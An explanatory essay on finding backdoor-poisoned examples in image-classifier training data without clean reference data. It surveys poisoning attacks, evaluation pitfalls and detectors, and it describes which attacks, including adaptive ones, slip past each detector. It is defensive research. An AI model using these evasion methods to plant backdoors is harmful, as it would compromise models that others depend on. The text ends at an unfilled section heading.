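# Evaluating Methods for Finding Backdoor Data Without a Clean Reference Set or a Known Poisoning Ratio

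## Backdoor data and the two things a defender usually lacks

A backdoor attack on a machine learning model is usually carried out through the training data. An attacker alters a small number of training examples so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Anyone who trains on outside data, such as scraped photographs, purchased datasets or files that volunteers upload, runs this risk. One defence is to search the training set for the altered examples and remove them before relying on the model.

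Researchers have proposed many methods for finding backdoor data, mostly for image classifiers, and often report very good results. These results are hard to compare because many of the methods start with either a set of examples already certified as clean or a figure for how much of the data is poisoned. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that a realistic defender can't count on having either.

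### How 500 images plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images of trucks, frogs and other things that are not birds, stamps the same small square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Bird is now the target class, the 500 altered images are the poisoned examples, and the poisoning ratio is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Within the bird class, the poisoned share is about 9%, because there are only 5,000 real bird images. Papers quote both kinds of figure, so a reader needs to check whether a percentage refers to the whole training set or to the target class.

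During training, the model learns to associate the square with the label "bird", because the square is the only thing in the truck pictures that predicts that label, and it does so every time. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gives one reason why so few examples are enough. Standard training gives more weight to examples that the model still gets wrong, so 500 hard images affect the model much more than 500 easy ones.

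Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images have no square on them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, describes a user who accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out images reaches some target. A backdoored model can easily pass that check. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with just 150 stamped and relabelled images. The resulting model scored 91.5% on clean test images, against 92.0% for a model trained without poison. With the trigger added, 99.9% of test images went to the target class. A half-point drop in accuracy gives little warning, and in the same experiments a model with a different backdoor scored 92.1%, slightly better than the clean one.

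That 99.9% is the attack success rate, or ASR. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger to an image $x$, $y$ is the image's true class and $t$ is the target class. In the bird example, the tester sets aside the 1,000 test images that really are birds, stamps the other 9,000, and counts how many the model calls birds. Leaving out the real birds matters. If they stayed in, a perfectly innocent model would show an "attack success rate" of nearly 10% just by recognising birds.

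The formula does not fully define attack success rate (ASR). Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, averaged their success rate on traffic signs over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack. Several attackers also use a faint trigger in the training data and a stronger one at test time. An ASR therefore depends on the model, the trigger and the choice of test images.

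### Wrong labels, right labels, and nine attacks

The bird attack is a dirty-label attack: it changes the labels of the poisoned examples as well as the pixels. Its weakness is that a person who looks at a truck labelled "bird" will notice. Turner and colleagues tried a crude version of such an inspection. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and looked at the images whose labels it found least plausible. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned ones, where a random 300 would contain fewer than one. (Even this rudimentary search began with clean data.)

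In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples look correctly labelled. Stamping the square on real birds and leaving the labels alone mostly fails, because the model can recognise a bird without the square. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the classes they tried. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) puts the share needed on CIFAR-10 at about 70% of the class. To alter fewer images, an attacker has to make the trigger easier for the model to learn or the real features harder.

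The attacks that recur in tests of detectors differ mainly in what they leave for a detector to find:

- BadNets (dirty-label) is the fixed patch of the bird example. Every poisoned image has the same few pixels and a plainly wrong label, which makes it about the easiest case there is.
- Blended (dirty-label) mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image, so there is no patch to look for. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only around 50 such images among some 600,000 to pass 90% success on face recognition.
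- WaNet (dirty-label) bends the image slightly and adds nothing to it. In a test by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, people failed to spot 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% at most for four older kinds of trigger. The labels are still wrong.
- The label-consistent attack (clean-label) distorts images of the target class until they are hard to classify, then adds a patch for the model to lean on. The labels survive inspection, though the patch still repeats from image to image.
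- SIG (clean-label) lays a faint wave pattern over images of the target class. Barni and colleagues found that attacks of this kind on handwritten digits weakened quickly once they altered less than a fifth of the class, so there is usually a lot of poison to find.
- Narcissus (clean-label) computes a trigger that points towards the target class itself. It needs 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10, and its trigger resembles features the model ought to learn anyway.
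- TaCT (dirty-label) works only on chosen source classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, added correctly labelled "cover" images that also carry the trigger, which forces the model to consider the trigger and the content together and makes poisoned images look more like clean ones inside the model.
- Adaptive-Blend (dirty-label) gives each poisoned image a random half of a blended pattern and leaves half of the poisoned images with their true labels. Four detectors that look for a separate cluster of poisoned images caught between none and 13.3% of the relabelled ones.
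- DFST (dirty-label) repaints images in a new style, such as the light of a sunrise. The pixel changes differ from one image to the next, so a search for a shared pattern has little to hold on to.

In their original form, WaNet and DFST also control the training process, which puts them outside a setting where the attacker can only supply data. Nguyen and Tran added a special training mode to WaNet because models trained in the ordinary way learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing defence caught them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, similarly found that without such control, a DFST model learned a purplish tint and ignored the rest of the style. Pal and colleagues use only the poisoned data from both attacks and don't alter training. That is the right choice for testing a search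 of a dataset, but a good result against this version of WaNet doesn't show that a method works against the full attack.

### A list of suspects is not a verdict on the model

Finding poisoned examples is a different task from deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues call the latter model scanning. The scanner receives a trained model and some natural images, and must determine whether any trigger exists that would hijack the model. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) defines the former as identifying the individual poisoned examples in an untrustworthy dataset.

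Detecting that a dataset contains poison and identifying the poisoned images are separate problems. If a scanner correctly reports poisoning, the owner of a 50,000-image dataset still doesn't know which images to remove. A detector that always returns a list of suspects will return one even for a clean dataset. When Qi and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures, a well-known detector, on data with no poison in it, it discarded 15% of the images.

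A third, easier task is to pick out some examples that are almost certainly clean. It is easier because, as Pal and colleagues point out, clean data is abundant. In the bird example, a randomly chosen image has a 99% chance of being clean, so a method can do very well at finding clean images while being nearly useless at finding the poisoned ones.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors give each training example a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and flag everything above a cutoff. Suppose one of them produces these counts on the bird dataset (the numbers are invented):

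| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 990 | 48,510 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,440 | 48,560 | 50,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 990 of 49,500, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 450 of 1,440, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the flagged examples are therefore clean, even though the TPR is high and the FPR is low.

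The reason is that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. With poisoning ratio $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

With the same TPR and FPR, precision rises to 83% if the poisoning ratio is 10% and falls to about 2% if it is 0.05%, the ratio Narcissus needs. A defender therefore can't determine from TPR and FPR alone what fraction of the flagged samples is poisoned.

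Published results show the same effect. Pal and colleagues' detector found every BadNets example in CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 10%, with an FPR of 15.6%. On 50,000 images, that means flagging 5,000 poisoned images and about 7,000 clean ones, a precision of roughly 42%. At a ratio of 5%, it again found every poisoned example, with an FPR of 16.6% and a precision of about 24%. AUROC, which summarises how well the scores rank poisoned examples above clean ones across all cutoffs, does not reveal this problem.

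### No clean data, no hand-set cutoff

Pal and colleagues state that a practical detector should not require the defender to have a trusted clean dataset in addition to the suspect one, or to set a cutoff, whether by rule of thumb or from knowledge of the poisoning ratio.

Pal and colleagues support the clean-data condition mainly with a medical example. Autism researchers have collected home videos of children, which parents film and upload to a portal. To certify some of those videos as clean, somebody would have to monitor the filming and uploading. Parents may not consent to that, and children may behave differently when watched, which would spoil the data. Pal and colleagues also cite an industry survey in which companies that buy machine learning as a service expect the provider to handle security, and so have little interest in collecting clean data themselves.

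Of the two examples, the video one seems much stronger to me, and probably would to any reader who has to pay for the data.

A provider can pay to build a clean set itself even if the client is reluctant, but no amount of money would let it place an observer in every family's home.

The amount of clean data a detector needs can be tiny, which is a fair objection to the condition. Yuan and colleagues assume ten clean images per class, a hundred in all for CIFAR-10, and their detector still had a TPR above 90% on many attacks with one image per class. Somebody could check a hundred images by eye, and that would be enough against dirty-label attacks with visible triggers. But inspection only confirms that the label fits and that nothing odd is visible. It can't rule out a slight warp or a faint wave, and those are the cases where a defender most needs to know that the images are clean.

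The right cutoff depends on the poisoning ratio, the kind of attack and the dataset, and a defender seldom knows the first two. Pal and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier defences and found none that worked without clean data and also set the cutoff automatically. Eight needed no clean data but left the cutoff to the user, three set the cutoff automatically but needed clean data, and one needed both clean data and a cutoff from the user. Pal and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which they say meets both conditions, but their review still shows that methods very often use clean data to set the cutoff.

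### What the evaluator knows and the defender does not

To test a detector, a researcher first acts as the attacker, choosing the trigger and target class and poisoning a known list of examples, and then acts as the defender, running the detector on the resulting dataset. The researcher therefore knows which examples are poisoned, but the simulated defender does not. The defender has the dataset and its labels and can train any model on them, but cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), because that requires adding the unknown trigger to test images.

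An evaluation is realistic only if the detector receives none of the evaluator's knowledge of the poisoning before it outputs its list of suspected examples. The evaluator can then use all of that knowledge to grade the list. A test that gives the detector such information beforehand, such as the true number of poisoned examples, is an oracle setting. It can still be useful for measuring how well a method could do at best, provided the researcher labels it as an oracle setting.

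Some leaks are easy to overlook. Yuan and colleagues drew their clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set, and they knew those images were clean because they had done the poisoning themselves. A leak can also happen by coincidence, when a detector's fixed quota matches the number of poisoned examples. One method they compared, ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning), flags the examples that a model fits most easily early in training. The published rates imply that it flagged 5,000 of the 50,000 images each time. Against BadNets, where exactly 5,000 images were poisoned, its TPR and precision were both 89.7%. Against SIG, where 2,500 were poisoned, its TPR was slightly higher, at 90.8%, but its precision fell to 45.4% because the quota was now twice the number of poisoned images.

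The evaluator also decides which images count as backdoor data. The standard form of Adaptive-Blend puts the trigger on 150 relabelled images and on another 150 that keep their true labels. Qi and colleagues count only the relabelled images when they report how much a detector caught, so a detector that flagged all 300 and one that flagged only the relabelled 150 would both score 100%.

Tuning is probably the hardest leak to close. Yuan and colleagues varied one of their detector's internal cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.1 and plotted TPR and FPR at each value. Low settings missed a lot of poison and higher ones were safe, but making the plot required knowing which examples were poisoned. A defender with one suspect dataset can't make that plot, and has to hope that a setting chosen on other attacks will suit this dataset.

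## Detectors that need no clean data, and what each assumes

Without a clean reference set, a detector can't compare suspect examples with trusted ones. It has only the suspect dataset, which is mostly clean, but nobody knows which examples are the clean ones. It therefore has to assume something about how poisoned examples differ from the rest, either in the data or in their effect on a model. If that assumption is wrong for a particular attack, the detector usually still produces scores, and they look no different from good ones.

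### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every detector must make some assumption about the data. Researchers often treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Finding outliers requires a specific assumption about the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and without one, a detector can't distinguish a trigger from any other feature of the data.

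Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. It isn't obvious that a detector should flag the altered cat pictures, because a cat in a hat is unusual but still a possible photograph with a correct label.

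Backdoor-like behavior can occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a normally trained model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes a "deer" prediction more likely.

These examples demonstrate the point but don't prove it, and the hats do look pasted on. The tennis ball also makes it harder to decide how to grade a detector. A detector that flags tennis balls has found something an attacker could exploit, but each photograph counts as a false positive because nobody altered it.

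### Assuming the backdoor is the strongest feature

If some guess is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose to guess that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ of its training examples have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours an example's label. The strength of the feature is then

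$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more training example with the feature helps the model on other examples that have it. If $p$ training examples carry the trigger $\phi_p$, the assumption is that

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some margin $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. The fraction $\alpha$ comes from the method, which trains many models on random subsets of the data. With half-size subsets, $\alpha$ is one half.

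This assumption is attractive because it is linked to the attack's success. A model trained on none of the poison does badly on triggered examples, and a model trained on all of it does well, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poison is added. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's feature. This second argument is weaker, because a defender does have a reason to care more about a trigger that someone planted deliberately.

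To find the strongest feature, the method trains 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. It then fits a "datamodel" for each example, a list of weights that predicts a model's output on that example from which training examples were in its half. Training on some stamped trucks labelled "bird" helps the model predict "bird" for the others, so these trucks should form a block of examples with large mutual weights. Finding the best block exactly takes too much computation, so the method runs a local search from 1,000 random starts for each of several block sizes. An example's score depends on how often it ends up in a block.

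The steep climb can happen at fewer poisoned images than the training subsets contain, though. In one of eight tests, a dirty-label attack poisoned 5% of the data, so a subset of half the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The model had by then learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was essentially zero, and the AUROC of the strength estimates was only 60.9%. With subsets of 30%, which contained about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

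Khaddaj and colleagues calculated those two figures using the true list of poisoned examples, so they measure whether the assumption holds, not how well the detector works. The scores from the actual search had AUROCs between 74.4% and 95.5% across the eight tests. That range already includes the switch to smaller subsets, which a defender would not have known to make.

### An impossibility theorem, and what its detector may see

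Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a formal limit. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether $N$ training examples all come from a clean distribution $P_0$, or whether each has some fixed chance of coming from a backdoor distribution $P_b$ instead. The detector must determine which happened. They distinguish four types of detector by what it may access:

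- Type 0 gets the trained model and some extra clean examples.
- Type 1 gets the training set itself and some extra clean examples.
- Type 2 gets the training set and the clean distribution $P_0$, so it can compute how probable any example is and draw as many new clean ones as it likes.
- Type 3 gets all that and the backdoor distribution $P_b$ too.

The theorem is about Type 2. It measures the gap between $P_0$ and $P_b$ by total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the distance is at least $1-\beta$, for some small $\beta$ above zero. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every Type 2 detector there is some pair $P_0$, $P_b$ on which it is wrong half the time, no better than the coin. If there are only $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible examples, a detector that keeps its error rate to $\alpha$ (here an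 error rate, not the subset fraction above) needs a training set large enough that

$$N(N + L) \geq L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1), \qquad L = -\log(2\alpha)$$

For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, that requires more than $10^{3697}$ training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

Distributions this far apart can still be hard to distinguish. Suppose clean images are drawn evenly from an enormous catalogue, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of it. The total variation distance is 0.999, and anyone with the secret list would spot the poison immediately. A defender who knows only the catalogue sees images from the catalogue, with no repeats, and can't tell which distribution they came from. Repeats become likely only when the number of images seen approaches the square root of the length of the secret list, which is why the bound grows with the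 number of possible images.

A reference-free detector has less information than Type 1, since it gets the training set but no clean examples, so the limit applies to it too. However, the theorem concerns whether the dataset as a whole contains poison, while these detectors look for the poisoned examples. A method that found poisoned examples whenever there were any, and flagged nothing in a clean dataset, would also answer the theorem's question, so no such method can work against every attack. This argument doesn't cover a detector that always returns a list of suspected examples. Pichler and colleagues also extend the result to classifying a single new example, given the training set and $P_0$. If half the trials pair a clean dataset with a clean example and half pair a poisoned dataset with a backdoored one, the detector again does no better than guessing in the worst case.

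Every detector has some attack that beats it, but that doesn't mean a single attack beats them all. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific settings.

The theorem also doesn't require the backdoor to work. $P_b$ can be any distribution far enough from $P_0$, including a secret list with no pattern that a network could learn. Pichler and colleagues construct one toy case where the attack succeeds. The detector projects 150 points onto a line and tests whether they are distributed as clean points would be. The attacker, who knows the line, relabels about half of the points and moves them without changing the projected distribution. This shifts the classifier's decision boundary, but the test doesn't detect the attack (p = 0.24). But a real attacker needs a network to learn the trigger from a fairly small number of examples, and most practical detectors look for signs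 of that learning.

### A perfect detector can exist without anyone having it

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They start from Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics. If an example is equally likely to come from either of two distributions, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2)\right)$$

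Pan and colleagues argue that stamping, warping or otherwise altering an image moves it outside the clean distribution. The two distributions then have no overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero, which means a perfect detector exists.

The two results are compatible because the impossibility theorem has an exception for this case. When $\beta = 0$, the bound on $N$ disappears, and a detector that knows $P_0$ can flag anything that $P_0$ could never produce. The disagreement is over whether poisoned photographs ever meet that condition. Pan and colleagues state it as a requirement that poisons do not occur naturally in the clean distribution. A cat in a hat violates this requirement, and a truck labelled "bird" may too, since big datasets contain labelling mistakes.

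Even when the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap, Le Cam's bound guarantees only that some rule separates them. That rule flags every image in the region where clean images never fall, so writing it down requires knowing that region. A dataset of 50,000 photographs is not enough to identify it, because almost every possible clean photograph is also missing from the dataset. Pan and colleagues use a clean reference set (1,000 images in their tests) to look for a workable rule, so their detector is not reference-free.

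### Separate clusters in the last layer

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. The last hidden layer reduces the image to a list of numbers, called its representation, which the network uses to pick a class. Three well-known detectors train a model on the suspect data and then examine the representations one label at a time. They assume latent separability, meaning that the representations of poisoned and clean examples with the same label fall in different regions. This is plausible in the bird example, because the model recognises a real bird by its wings and beak but a stamped truck by the square.

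Activation clustering, from 2018, compresses the representations of all 5,500 images labelled "bird" and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. If the split looks suspicious, for instance because the groups are well separated, the method flags the whole smaller group without giving each image a graded score.

K-means always returns two groups, so if the main division within a class isn't between poisoned and clean images, the split may instead fall between, say, birds in flight and birds on the ground. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested activation clustering against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. It found none of the poisoned images and flagged 6% of the clean ones. Activation clustering is also bound to give the wrong answer for any class where the poisoned images are the majority.

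Spectral signatures, also from 2018, gives each example a score. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $x_i$, let $\bar{R}$ be the average representation for its label, and let $v$ be the direction in which the representations for that label vary the most (the top singular vector of the centred data). Then

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The score is high for an example that lies far from the average along the direction $v$. The method works if the gap between poisoned and clean images determines $v$. When poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of a label and their average lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance. For 500 stamped images among 5,500, that is about $0.083\Delta^2$. For the 25 images that Narcissus needs, among 5,000, it is about $0.005\Delta^2$, less than a sixteenth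 as much. Ordinary variation among birds can easily exceed that. In that case, this variation determines $v$, and the highest scores go to unusual birds.

SPECTRE, from 2021, is an attempt to fix this. It estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ that the clean examples would have on their own, using robust methods that limit the influence of a contaminated minority, and rescales every representation:

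$$\tilde{R}(x_i) = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\left(R(x_i) - \hat\mu\right)$$

After rescaling, clean examples vary by about the same amount in every direction. A direction with unusually high variation is therefore suspicious, even if its variation was small before rescaling. An example's score rises with its distance from the centre along such directions. Rescaling helps only if the estimate behind it is good, and that estimate gets worse as the poisoned share of the label grows.

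Published accounts disagree about whether SPECTRE needs clean data. Pal and colleagues list it as needing none. Pan and colleagues say it needs a clean set, as do Gao, Peng and colleagues in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*. Pal and colleagues' description fits the algorithm better, because SPECTRE uses robust estimation, which is designed to recover clean statistics from contaminated data. A defender with clean examples could estimate the covariance from those instead, which may explain the confusion. Both SPECTRE and spectral signatures need an estimate of the poisoning ratio to set their cutoff.

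None of the three works against an attacker who removes the separation. Adaptive-Blend removes it by including correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, which stop the model from predicting the target class from the trigger alone.

### Examples the model learns too quickly

ABL, from 2021, uses the loss instead of representations. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it measures how badly the model's output fits an example's label. A square in the corner is much easier to learn than the general appearance of a bird, so the loss should fall faster on stamped images than on clean ones in the first few epochs, or passes through the data.

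To widen the gap, ABL changes the training objective in this early phase to

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\ell(x_i) - \gamma\right) \cdot \ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell(x_i)$ is the ordinary loss on an example and $\gamma$ is a fixed floor. While the loss is above the floor, training reduces it as usual. Below the floor the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples end up hovering around the floor, while poisoned examples are so easy that they tend to slip below it anyway. The examples with the lowest loss are the suspects. ABL then uses them to make the model unlearn the backdoor, for which a small and fairly pure group is enough, and Pal and colleagues point out that it was never meant to find every poisoned example.

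Gao and colleagues tracked the loss on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images throughout training. With an ordinary white-square backdoor, the poisoned images always had the lower loss, as ABL assumes. With a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one source class (TaCT is an example), the loss curves overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher. The trigger is no longer a simple shortcut when the model must also use the image's content. With Narcissus, the poisoned loss was higher throughout, so an early-loss score would rate the poisoned images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

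Attacks without a single target class cause the same difficulty. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives each poisoned example the label of the next class, so a cat image with the trigger gets the label after "cat". In an untargeted attack, each poisoned example gets a random label. Hou and colleagues measured how quickly models learned these backdoors in the first ten epochs, using both BadNets and WaNet triggers. With one target class, the attack success rate soon approached 100%. In all-to-all and untargeted attacks, it stayed below the model's ordinary accuracy, so the backdoor was harder to learn than the ordinary task during those epochs.

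### Predictions that survive brightening

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the idea behind a 2023 method called SCALE-UP. It multiplies an image's pixel values by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 12, limits the results to the valid range, and checks how often a trained model's prediction stays the same. If $F(x)$ is the model's predicted class and $S$ is the set of eleven multipliers, the score is

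$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x) = F(n \cdot x)\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the predictions agree and 0 otherwise. An image that keeps its class at nine of the eleven multipliers scores 0.82. The assumption is that a model ties the trigger to the target class so firmly that the link survives heavy brightening, while a real bird soon becomes a white blur.

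Pal and colleagues found two main patterns in the images where this goes wrong. Some poisoned images score low because brightening quickly pushes their bright pixels to the maximum value, and the trigger disappears or merges with its background. In one CIFAR-10 image with a blended trigger, the trigger had practically vanished by the time pixel values were multiplied by 7. Some clean images score high because the object in them is dark. Multiplying small pixel values leaves the object's shape intact, so the model still classifies it correctly.

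Their masked version, MSPC, tries to brighten only the part of the image that contains the trigger:

$$\mathrm{MSPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \varphi\left(F(x),\, F(n \cdot x^m)\right), \qquad x^m = (x - \tau) \odot m$$

Here $\varphi$ is $+1$ if the two predictions agree and $-1$ if they don't. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel of the image by its number. Subtracting the small constant $\tau$ darkens the trigger slightly so that it lasts longer under brightening. With no mask and no darkening, MSPC is $2 \times \mathrm{SPC} - 1$, and a score above its built-in cutoff of zero means the prediction stayed the same at more than half of the multipliers. Any improvement over SPC's ranking must therefore come from the mask and the darkening.

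A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the method has to learn the mask and the list of suspects together. It first looks for a small mask that preserves the model's predictions on the current suspects after brightening. It then uses that mask to rescore every example and update the suspects, and repeats both steps. If this works, the mask converges on the trigger and hides most of the features that identify a clean image's class, so the model's prediction on that image changes.

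The method uses one mask for all the images, so it also assumes that something useful to the model appears in roughly the same place in every poisoned image. DFST fits this assumption poorly because it repaints each image differently, and Pal and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.575 against DFST. The shared mask is a likely cause, though they don't establish this.

They also tested the detector against an attacker who knows the method. Starting from a poisoned model and its learned mask, they optimised a trigger to lower the scores of poisoned images. The average score fell from 0.99 to −0.72, and the attack still worked every time. But when they used the new trigger to poison a fresh training run, the detector recovered to a mean AUROC of 0.95 over three runs. The reported standard deviation of 0.33 is impossible for three values with that mean, so it is probably a misprint, and the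 result is hard to judge without the correct figure.

Brightening images does little to help a defender detect poisoned ones in all-to-all and untargeted attacks. Hou and colleagues compared the model's confidence before and after brightening, and it fell about as much on poisoned images as on clean ones.

### Looking in every layer

Hou and colleagues concluded that early loss, prediction consistency and last-layer clusters all depend on the backdoor being easier to learn than the ordinary features. They then plotted the representations of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at different depths of a network. With an all-to-all BadNets attack, poisoned images were separated from clean ones in some shallow and middle layers but less so in the deep ones. With an all-to-all WaNet attack, hardly any single layer separated them clearly.

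The detector FLARE therefore trains a model on the suspect data and combines information from all its hidden layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image some pattern appears, and the network keeps a running average and spread for each map. FLARE uses these to score how ordinary each number is, giving low scores to both unusually high and unusually low numbers, and keeps the lowest score from each map. Together, the scores kept from all the layers form the example's representation.

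FLARE then compresses the representations and applies a clustering algorithm that gradually raises the density it requires of a cluster. Loose clusters break up early in this process and tight ones last. The stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$\kappa^C = \lambda_e^C - \lambda_s^C$$

where $\lambda_s^C$ is the density at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_e^C$ is the density just before it splits. Clean images can confuse matters by forming a tight cluster for each class, mostly because of the last few layers, where the network separates the classes. FLARE removes those layers one at a time until the larger cluster holds together. Finally it divides the dataset in two and flags the more stable half.

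Instead of assuming that the backdoor is easy to learn, FLARE assumes that poisoned examples share enough trigger-related activity to form one tight cluster, and that clean examples from all classes together form a single looser one. Both assumptions held up well in tests on 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones. FLARE did worst on untargeted WaNet, where it found 80.5% of the poisoned images. It found 92.1% against an adaptive attack that uses correctly labelled triggered images to reduce the separation between the clusters.

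The poisoning ratio in these tests was never below 2%, or 1,000 images in CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether 25 Narcissus images would form a stable cluster. The second assumption also depends on a setting that controls when FLARE stops removing layers. Under the label-consistent attack, FLARE flagged no clean images at the chosen value of 0.02, but flagged a third of them at 0.04.

### The loss after training has settled

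Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, also uses the loss. It assumes only that the loss on poisoned examples changes differently over time from the loss on clean ones, because the model is learning two tasks, the ordinary one and the backdoor. It doesn't assume that poisoned examples have a lower loss.

The defender trains a model normally and records the loss on each example after every epoch. Telltale keeps only the losses recorded after the loss on held-out data levels off, which it takes as a sign that the model has mostly finished learning. In a typical run of 120 epochs, this leaves about the last 30. A small network compresses each remaining curve to reduce noise, and a Fourier transform then expresses the curve as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Finally, the DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups curves that lie close together. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of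 clusters to be set in advance, so it can return a single cluster for a clean dataset.

Discarding the early epochs, which is the reverse of what ABL does, helped Telltale. Against Narcissus, it found 84% of the poisoned images with the full curves and 96% with the shortened ones.

The reason the Fourier step helps is less clear. A Fourier transform alone leaves the relative distances between curves unchanged, and DBSCAN works from distances, so the benefit probably comes from splitting the result into amplitude and phase. Gao and colleagues found that leaving the transform out raised the false positive rate from 0.17% to 40.1%. Some of that rise might come from a change of scale, since DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which curves are neighbours.

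In the WaNet test, Telltale missed 67 poisoned images, but the model didn't assign 40 of those to the target class, so they had no visible backdoor effect. Telltale also wrongly flagged 104 clean images, 61 of which the model misclassified. It evidently reacts to clean examples that the model never quite learns, so a dataset with many labelling errors could produce far more false alarms than CIFAR-10 does.

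Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on partial backdoors, Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend, and it found at least 95% of the poisoned images each time. All of those attacks have a single target class. With random labels, or a different target for each class, the poisoned examples might not share a pattern of loss. Hou and colleagues note that Telltale's evaluation included neither case.

### Assumptions and the attacks that break them

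| Detector | Assumption about poisoned examples | What breaks it, or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature | One more poisoned example helps the model more than one more example of any other feature | Dirty-label attack with so much poison that the model has already learned the trigger fully |
| Activation clustering | They form the smaller of two clusters within a label | Adaptive-Blend; some ordinary blended triggers |
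| Spectral signatures | They determine the direction of greatest variation within a label | Adaptive-Blend; very small amounts of poison |
| SPECTRE | They stand out once clean variation is equalised | Adaptive-Blend |
| ABL | The model learns them faster than clean examples | Partial backdoors; Narcissus; all-to-all and untargeted attacks |
| SPC | Their predicted class survives brightening | Triggers that brightening erases, such as blended ones; all-to-all and untargeted attacks |
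| MSPC | One mask isolates a trigger that survives brightening | DFST; all-to-all and untargeted attacks |
| FLARE | They form one tight cluster across all layers | Weakest on untargeted WaNet; untested below a 2% poisoning ratio |
| Telltale | Their loss follows a distinct pattern late in training | Untested on all-to-all and untargeted attacks |

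## What a clean reference set supplies, and what happens when it is contaminated

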